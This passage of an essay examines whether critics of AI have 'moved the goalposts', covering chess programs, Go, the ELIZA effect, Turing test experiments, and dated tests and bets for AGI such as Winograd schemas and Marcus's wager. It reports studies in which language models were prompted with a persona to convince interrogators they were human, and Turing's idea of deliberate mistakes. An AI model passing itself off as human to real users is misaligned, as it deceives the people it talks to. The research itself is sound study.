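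McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, described human methods that the winning chess programs did not use. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. But programmers wanted to win tournaments, which McCarthy compared to geneticists breeding racing fruit flies. Early programs considered only promising moves, as people do. From about 1969 programmers had the computer examine every move instead, which was feasible because a chess position offers only about 40. The programs also could not split a position into parts. McCarthy wrote that people would play almost as well on a board of 8 by 32 squares as on a normal one, because they would analyse different areas separately, but that the programs of the day would no longer be able to search deeply.

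This explains why chess can be a reasonable test for people but a bad one for machines. A person can't examine millions of positions, so has to rely on abilities that are also useful elsewhere. A machine that can examine that many doesn't need those abilities.

Van Gelder concluded that Deep Blue had real intelligence in chess and none in any other domain, pointing out that pure brute force would fail. With about 35 moves available at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means searching 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion, sequences. At 200 million a second, that would take about 160 days. Deep Blue had to skip most of them, using mathematical shortcuts as well as rules of thumb that its programmers had worked out with a grandmaster.

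The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, but he rejected the argument that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent, and that single neurons in a grandmaster's brain don't understand chess either. He used Hofstadter's comparison with flight for the opposite purpose, arguing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

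I find McDermott's version the more convincing of the two.

 

The objection that a machine is "just computation" would disqualify every machine, whatever it did. Narrowness is a much better objection because anyone can check it. Deep Blue, for example, couldn't play draughts. The demand for breadth also long predates Deep Blue's 1997 victory. In the 17th century, René Descartes proposed telling machines from people by trying to converse with them and seeing how many different things they could do.

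The same objection is harder to use against language models, which converse fluently and attempt a wide range of tasks. Van Gelder guessed in 1997 that common sense, the intelligence that ordinary conversation requires, "may well take centuries." A sceptic who says that some new task will turn out like chess therefore needs evidence of what today's models can't do, not just evidence from Deep Blue.

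### Go and *Jeopardy!*

People soon suggested other tests to replace chess. In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and proposed the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess could in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test was creativity, such as writing fiction.

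Go was harder than chess for computers because a position can offer up to 361 moves. McCarthy thought that a program would have to split the board into parts, and nobody knew how to make computers do that well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined search with neural networks that had learned to pick out promising moves and judge positions. So AlphaGo had some of the selectivity that McCarthy found lacking in chess programs, but it could only play Go. Anyone who had accepted McDermott's point in 1997 already had a reason not to treat skill at Go as sufficient for general intelligence.

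*Jeopardy!* never had the same standing as chess or Go. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the quiz show's greatest champions by searching a large store of text and scoring possible answers. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* mentions the win among other achievements but says it is "not at all clear they add up to a 'thinking machine.'" Hofstadter did not think more highly of Watson than of Deep Blue.

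### An experiment on what makes people human

AlphaGo also led to the most direct experiments on how people react to progress in AI. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. In 2023 they published *The AI Effect*, which covers five studies with 5,111 participants.

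In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. They saw only a small gap between the two on ten attributes, including logic, language, memory and recognising faces, and a large gap on the other ten, including humour, morality, love and having a personality. Santoro and Monin called the first ten "shared" and the other ten "distinctive".

In the second study, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and about 400 others read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Two further studies tested whether the effect came from thinking of something non-human in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in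 AI produced the effect.

The authors' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the direction of the shift but no effect sizes. With 400 people in each group, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider small. A reliable result in a study that large could therefore reflect only a slight change in people's views.

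Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the attributes that humans share with it, but these participants considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the others did. In the goalposts dispute, people are supposed to have downgraded chess. McCorduck's AI effect is this kind of downgrading, in which an ability loses status once machines master it. Santoro and Monin instead found that people gave more status to attributes machines seem to lack.

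The participants were also answering a question about human nature. Someone can consider love more essential to being human than logic and still think a machine without love could be AGI. None of the participants had to name a criterion for AGI, watch a machine meet it and decide whether to concede, and most were presumably not experts with published definitions to defend. The studies make it plausible that people feel a need to reserve something for humans, but they don't show that this explains what any particular sceptic says about AGI.

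Participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT's release, so repeating the study with people who use chatbots every day would be valuable. Later work has mostly asked related questions. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz, in which graduating science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress their creativity on their résumés. By contrast, Kim and McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when machines show social and emotional skills, people credit them with humanlike minds and then come to see actual people as less human.

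### The ELIZA effect

People can also overestimate machines. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what users typed into questions. If a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Weizenbaum was alarmed to find that even brief use could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." People now call it the ELIZA effect when someone reads far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant. Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which someone naive might take for gratitude.

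Much of the early evidence is anecdotal. The media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin argues that most users soon see through ELIZA and then either try to make it talk nonsense or play along to keep the conversation going.

Deep Blue provoked this reaction as well. After the 1996 match, Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, said of its intelligence, "You can feel it. You can smell it." In the second game of the 1997 match, the machine impressed Kasparov by choosing a quiet pawn move over a devastating queen move. Saletan reports that a printout later showed it had looked further ahead and found that the pawn move led to better positions. McDermott would probably answer that good judgment in chess consists of looking ahead in this way.

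Fluent language strengthens the bias. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell warns that people see human qualities in anything that talks to them in good English. A sceptic accused of the AI effect can therefore just as easily accuse the believer of the ELIZA effect, but neither accusation settles what the machine can do.

Mitchell recommends controlled experiments instead. Her model is the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who investigated Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Pfungst found that the horse was reading unconscious signals in people's faces. It failed when it couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell describes a similar check on an AI system that was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers removed the diagrams, the system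 could still answer the questions, apparently from associations in their wording.

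## The Turing test before and after chatbots passed it

Conversation is a much broader test than chess, because the questioner can bring up almost anything. Language models have now passed several versions of the conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and hardly anyone has concluded from this alone that AGI is here. This would be a clear case of moving the goalposts only if people had agreed beforehand that a pass would be enough.

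### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later researchers have used a simpler version, in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

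Turing liked this format because the questions could cover almost any subject, while looks, voice and strength would not matter. In one of his examples, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, after a pause of 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

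The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt." Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks. He pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion." He doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine's answers an easy trick if it could explain why its sonnet mentioned a summer's day and not a winter's day.

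Turing admitted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would play the imitation game badly, just as slow arithmetic would give away a person pretending to be a machine. But he saw no reason to worry about this if a machine played well. So he treated success as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, or for whatever is worth discussing under that name.

Some scholars think even this overstates the game's importance. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* argues that Turing was careful to call it a "game" and that commentators turned it into a test. But Turing did call it his "criterion for 'thinking'", and other people read it that way. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition or a "strong criterion", although neither thought of running it.

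### Pass marks, prizes and a bet

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast, not the criterion. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that in 1952 he said a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass. The two predictions are compatible, because fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is easier than fooling them as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

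Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted," but the claim that machines think is still disputed.

Turing left many practical details open, so the people who later ran the test had to choose them. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, used conversations of 5 to 25 minutes and gave the best chatbot a bronze medal each time. No program won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-player game, or the gold, which also required a robot body. After the first contest, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

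In 2014, the organisers of an event marking the 60th anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its weak answers. The organisers had also mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark, so the chatbot had to fool only 30 percent of the judges. The bots in the online game "Human or Not?" did better by that standard. More than 1.5 million people played it, and after two minutes they failed to recognise the bot in 40 percent of the games against one.

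Two people who disagreed about AI had already set a much higher bar. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. The terms of Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) send the $20,000 stake to a foundation of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

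- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member fills in the details. The rules can change only for stated reasons, such as unfairness or a conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

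Kurzweil had good reason to welcome an early pass, but he found Goostman lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. The bet runs until the end of 2029. In November 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules.

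### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler format, in which each interrogator talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that their best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54 and 67 percent, which they called a pass. That was rather generous, because interrogators still judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4.

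The three-party version is harder to pass because the interrogator can compare a machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. A typical conversation lasted about four minutes and contained eight messages.

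All the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and some background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. The two researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

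The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
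| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people when it used the persona, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The ELIZA row also shows that the Goostman organisers had set a low standard. Interrogators correctly chose the person over ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 77 percent of the time, only seven points above the organisers' 70 percent mark.

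Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that no machine should ever score above 50 percent, and that a higher score means the experimenters did something wrong. But the score is believable, because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how a person chats, and a real person may not fit it. The human witnesses also had not been coached to play an introverted 19-year-old. The score shows skill at matching interrogators' expectations, not that the machine is more human than people are.

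The conversations are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Turing's sample questions might suggest. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They often based their verdicts on stylistic cues such as typos. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it *lacked* knowledge were unusually likely to be right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making human-like mistakes. Turing had foreseen this tactic, but he also expected interrogators to ask about chess and poetry.

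Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the persona is a mere trick by saying that every program needs instructions, and that a machine must seem more human than half of its human rivals to reach 50 percent. These are fair points in favor of saying the models passed, but it is less clear that they passed by themselves, because a person had worked out which character they should play. Bergen suspects that the models could appear human but were worse at working out how to do so.

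### Longer and stricter tests

An obvious objection to these experiments is that five minutes is too short. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds 396 15-minute games with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Even with the extra time, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

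Temtsin and her colleagues, at Oregon State University and the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got the opposite result. They removed the time limit and also ran Turing's original man-and-woman game to apply his own standard. Interrogators identified the man and woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, but detected GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims of a pass were premature and that short time limits might explain them.

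Their own data give this explanation little support, since game length had no significant effect on accuracy. The prompt is a more likely cause. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen, whose results show how much a prompt can matter, succeeded with a prompt that called for slang. GPT-4-Turbo is also a much older model than GPT-5, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems.

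In May 2026 Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish, described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because Finnish makes up a small share of training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also let the model write its own role prompt, which partly answers Bergen's doubt. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and were usually wrong when they relied on language.

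The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each. The sample was also small. Leaving out the undecided judges, 17 of 33 were correct, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 68 percent. The experiment shows that Finnish judges weren't good at spotting the model, but it can't rule out a modest ability to do so.

Better judges or better incentives might make the test harder to pass. Rahimov and his colleagues gave a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a humanlike prompt. People identified it in 18 of 41 games (44 percent) when they chatted with one partner for two minutes. They identified it in 22 of 31 games (71 percent) when they chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes, with a quiz on the rules and a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. A two-minute test that such a small model can pass is too easy, but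 Rahimov and his colleagues changed several conditions at once, so nobody can tell which one helped.

Specialist judges can also find gaps. In an earlier test that Segersven ran with rock climbers, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A spoken test is also harder to pass. *Human or Machine?* (2026) evaluated several speech systems and none passed, although listeners recognised up to 87 percent of real human conversations in English. Turing deliberately excluded voices, so that failure doesn't count against a pass on his terms.

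None of these experiments reached the two hours per candidate that Kurzweil and Kapor require, so someone who accepts only their version can consistently say that no machine has passed. Anyone who asked for five minutes of ordinary chat has to admit that machines have passed.

### People who rejected the test in advance

Several famous critics denied that passing would be enough long before any machine came close.

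In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass Chinese questions into the room, and the book tells him which symbols to send back. They think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give all the right answers by following a program and still understand nothing. (A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand.)

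A year later, the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He supported this with an imaginary machine that works from a look-up table, an example Tim Maudlin still uses against claims that AGI has arrived. The machine's programmers list everything a judge could type first and store a sensible reply to each. For each reply, they list everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered the full length of the test. During the test, the machine only has to find the conversation so far in its table and print the next line. It would answer as well as an intelligent person without working anything out.

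Nobody could build this machine. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, and with 26 letters and a space there are 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, possible messages of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to work for imaginary cases too. But GPT-4.5 can't have passed by looking up whole conversations in such a table, so critics need another reason to think its answers don't come from intelligence.

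What the imaginary machine shows is also disputed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

Other critics thought the test was a bad target for research. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Kenneth Ford called passing it "not a sensible goal" and said that following Turing's vision was now harming the field. A LessWrong post, *The flawed Turing test*, offered to bet that the first system to pass would be neither conscious nor intelligent. Its reason was Campbell's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working towards it. Jones and Bergen's search for the best prompt is a mild example, since they were selecting prompts for success at the test rather than for intelligence.

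These critics may all have been wrong about what passing the test would show, but it would be unfair to accuse them of changing position in 2025, because they published their objections when even the best chatbots were far from passing it.

### People who endorsed it

People who accepted the Turing test are more interesting here than those who rejected it, because they had a position to retract. McCarthy and Minsky treated the test as a criterion, but McCarthy died in 2011 and Minsky in 2016, before chatbots passed it, so nobody can know whether they would have conceded.

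The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended indistinguishability from humans as a scientific criterion. But he had already proposed a stricter version, the "Total Turing Test", which also requires a robot to deal with the physical world as people do. If he now says that a chatbot needs a body to qualify, he is repeating a condition he set more than thirty years ago.

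Robert French did change his mind about the test. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that no computer could pass a rigorous version unless it had experienced the world as people do. He thought questions about unconscious associations, such as whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal, would expose it. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he urged researchers to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. He wrote this ten years before ChatGPT, so he can't have been reacting to a machine's success.

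French's earlier prediction now looks doubtful, though. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, probably because the training data contain so much writing about subjects such as love and the weather. French could reply that the interrogators weren't rigorous, and the rock climbers give him some support.

Kurzweil has the clearest record. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that passing the test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans." He fixed the terms of his bet with Kapor in 2002, and in 2014 he rejected a claimed pass that would have favored him. If a machine passes under those terms and Kapor pays but denies that it has human-level intelligence, whether Kapor has moved the goalposts will depend on whether he had agreed that passing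 would show such intelligence, or only to the terms of the bet.

Jones and Bergen acknowledged the Turing test's limits before a machine passed it in their research, though Bergen's later comments might suggest that they changed their position afterwards. In their 2023 paper, written when GPT-4 still fell short of people, they mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" and defended it mainly as a test of communication and deception. Bergen now says that the machine's success "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

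Rahimov and his colleagues come closer to moving the goalposts. They accept that language models pass traditional versions of the Turing test, but propose an "Ultimate Turing Test" that would add images, speech, creative work, programming and eventually physical tasks. Their experiment gives them a good independent reason to ask for longer games and better-motivated judges, but not for physical tasks, which Turing deliberately excluded. Still, they proposed the new test in 2025 and, as far as the paper shows, had not promised to accept an easier one.

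Many other people called the test the standard for machine intelligence but never said what they would do if a machine passed. Some of them have probably moved the goalposts, but nobody can say how many without their earlier statements.

### A pass that "barely made the news"

In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that GPT-4.5's decisive pass of the Turing test "barely made the news." He says this was because the target had shifted, and by 2025 people expected AGI to do PhD-level mathematics and write prizewinning fiction as well as chat.

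The result did draw some responses. Discover's *ChatGPT4.5 Crosses The Turing Test Threshold* announced that machines had finally passed as human. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* wanted stricter conditions before anyone called it a pass. Later in 2025, *Nature* asked whether the test even needed a replacement, and *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, argued for retiring the test.

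A less suspicious explanation for the muted response is that the result wasn't surprising. The public had already heard that a machine had passed, from the Goostman organisers in 2014 and again in 2023, when a *Nature* headline said that ChatGPT had broken the test. Huge numbers of people had also been chatting with language models for over two years, so they already knew that the models were fluent.

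Even some people who say that AGI has arrived give the Turing test a modest role. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first is Turing-test conversation, the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think current models reach the second level, and they base their claim on the whole body of evidence rather than a single decisive test.

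## Other tests and bets set in advance, and what became of them

People have proposed many alternatives to the Turing test as signs of general intelligence in a machine, including household chores, university degrees and paid work, and a few sceptics have bet money on specific tasks. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that none of these tests is generally accepted. But many have an author and a date, so anyone can compare what people asked for with what they said later.

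The table lists nine of them. "Indicative" means that the author offered a pass as evidence, not as proof.

| Test | What a machine has to do | Offered as | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lovelace test (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) | Produce something, by a repeatable process, that its designers can't explain from its design | Necessary for having a mind | Disputed, because people disagree about what counts as explaining |
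| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | "Perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" | Indicative, scored by the share of jobs | Partly met; Nilsson died in 2019 |
| Coffee test (Wozniak, 2007) | Go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee | At first, only an example of what robots couldn't do | No accepted pass |
| Winograd schema challenge (Levesque, 2011) | Work out what a pronoun refers to when that seems to take common sense | Close to sufficient for thinking | Machines passed by 2019; backers conceded this but not that the machines had common sense |
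| Robot student test (Goertzel, 2012) | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree | Sufficient | No accepted pass; Goertzel finds no creative spark in Astra |
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus, 2020) | Meet four criteria, all on a screen | A definition for forecasting | Still open in mid-2025 |
| "General" AI (Metaculus, 2020) | Meet four criteria, one of them physical | A definition for forecasting | Still open in January 2026 |
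| Five tasks (Marcus, 2022) | Do three of the five in 2029 | Sufficient to win a bet about AGI | Musk never took the bet |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) | Do eight of the ten by the end of 2027 | "Strong evidence" of generality | Running; Marcus counts about zero so far |

### Winograd schemas

Machines have clearly passed only one of these tests, which Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, designed to be harder to fake than conversation. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine has to say what "it" is. Readers know that it is the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Since one word reverses the answer, grammar doesn't help, and Levesque tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve with statistics about which words occur together. He thought a machine that answered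 a series of these questions correctly would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person.

The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58 percent, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models trained further on similar sentences were scoring above 90 percent. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus, Leora Morgenstern and a colleague accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the challenge ten years earlier.

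This is closer to moving the goalposts than almost anything in the history of the Turing test, because people who had promoted a test rejected the obvious conclusion when machines passed it. But their reason wasn't new. Levesque had said at the start that the sentences should defeat statistical methods, so when such methods succeeded, the natural conclusion was that he had been wrong about the sentences. The paper acknowledges this failed prediction about what the task requires by using the word "defeat" in its title.

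### The Lovelace and employment tests

The Lovelace test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors proposed that a machine originates something only if its designers can't explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

The result depends on what counts as an explanation. If it means tracing a sentence of a chatbot's output through billions of numerical settings, nobody can do it, so even the weak language models of 2019 passed. If a general description of the training is enough, an engineer can explain any output, and no model will ever pass. Neither definition separates Astra from much weaker systems, so the test doesn't help settle whether AGI has arrived.

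Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This test is hard to revise later, but Nilsson did not set the fraction that would count as a pass. Marcus has another objection to such economic measures. Engineers could in principle automate every job with a separate specialised system, and none of those systems would be general.

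### Tests that need a body

One proposed test for AGI is making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Ben Goertzel and others adopted it from an example by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who wasn't trying to define AGI. The task requires recognising the coffee machine, finding the coffee and a mug, and guessing what the buttons do, which almost any adult can manage.

Machines have done much worse at such tasks than at written tests. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. But the robot had practised the job, and Wozniak's example requires an unfamiliar house. According to *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks said in September 2026 that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

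Goertzel's test is one of the few that were plainly offered as sufficient for AGI. He said in 2012 that he would consider human-level AGI to exist once a robot could take a degree in the same way as a human student. Language models can now do a lot of university coursework, but he asked for a robot that attends classes, so his doubt that Astra is AGI is consistent with his test.

Failure at these tests is hard to interpret. A robot might fail to make coffee because it doesn't understand kitchens, or because its fingers are clumsy. A paralysed person would fail too, and we wouldn't doubt their intelligence. One way to tell the two causes apart would be to give a model a camera and let it direct someone who has never made coffee and does only what it tells them. If this worked in one unfamiliar kitchen after another, the model would lack only the physical ability to make coffee itself.

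Someone who first thought of coffee after language models had passed the text-based tests also needs to explain why hands matter.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, the forecasting site, has two questions that people often treat as public definitions of AGI. The easier one asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" system. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
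- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, about "general" AI, has four other criteria:

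- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text;
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, if it has a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90 percent on a large collection of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject;
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems from job interviews on the first attempt.

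Both questions also require the system to be unified, so that nobody can win by bolting together a chess program and a chatbot.

The SAT item limits how many exams a program's training data may include. This was a sensible way in 2020 to stop engineers from drilling a program on old exams, but it has since become outdated. GPT-4 scored well above the required level in 2023, but companies now train models on so much of the internet that their training data probably includes far more than ten exams. On a strict reading, a model could therefore fail this school mathematics item even if it could prove theorems that no human has proved.

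Language models were averaging above 90 percent on the harder question's exam criterion by 2024, so it is no longer much of an obstacle. The two-hour conversation and the model car are more demanding. The question was still open in January 2026, when the podcaster Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the forecast had slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 over the previous year.

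These criteria are exact and dated, but no one has to accept them as a definition of AGI. A forecaster who answers "2033" is predicting when Metaculus will close the question, and may not believe that the system that meets the criteria will be AGI. It is easier to show that someone has moved the goalposts if that person agreed to a test in advance.

### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in a letter titled *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. The letter already contained the definition of AGI that Marcus later dated to May 2023, a year after he had actually published it.

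He then made the definition practical by predicting that in 2029 AI would still not be able to do five things:

1. "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what motivates them;
2. read a novel and "reliably answer questions" about its plot and characters, going beyond the literal text;
3. "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen";
4. "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing together existing code;
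5. take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

If AI could do at least three of the tasks, Musk or anyone else who had taken the bet would win. Marcus argued that one or two successes couldn't show that a machine was general. Within days the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others joined him, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced the larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk didn't accept the bet.

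Marcus could lose the bet without having to concede that AGI exists. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he calls the tasks "concrete examples" and says that he will be satisfied when machines meet the definition, "and not until." A machine could therefore do three of the tasks, which would lose him the bet, and still lack human reliability in his view. A reader could fairly assume otherwise, since the bet was about whether AGI would exist.

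In June 2024, when no machine had yet won, he added a condition that a single system must do all three, and openly marked the addition with italics and the date. The condition makes the bet harder to win, but it is a fairly obvious clarification, since the original letter already gave generality as the reason for asking for three.

Forecasters expected Marcus to lose on these terms. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also reported forecasts for the older list. Forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030. For individual tasks, they gave 99 percent for the novel and 90 percent for the proofs.

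### The Marcus–Brundage bet

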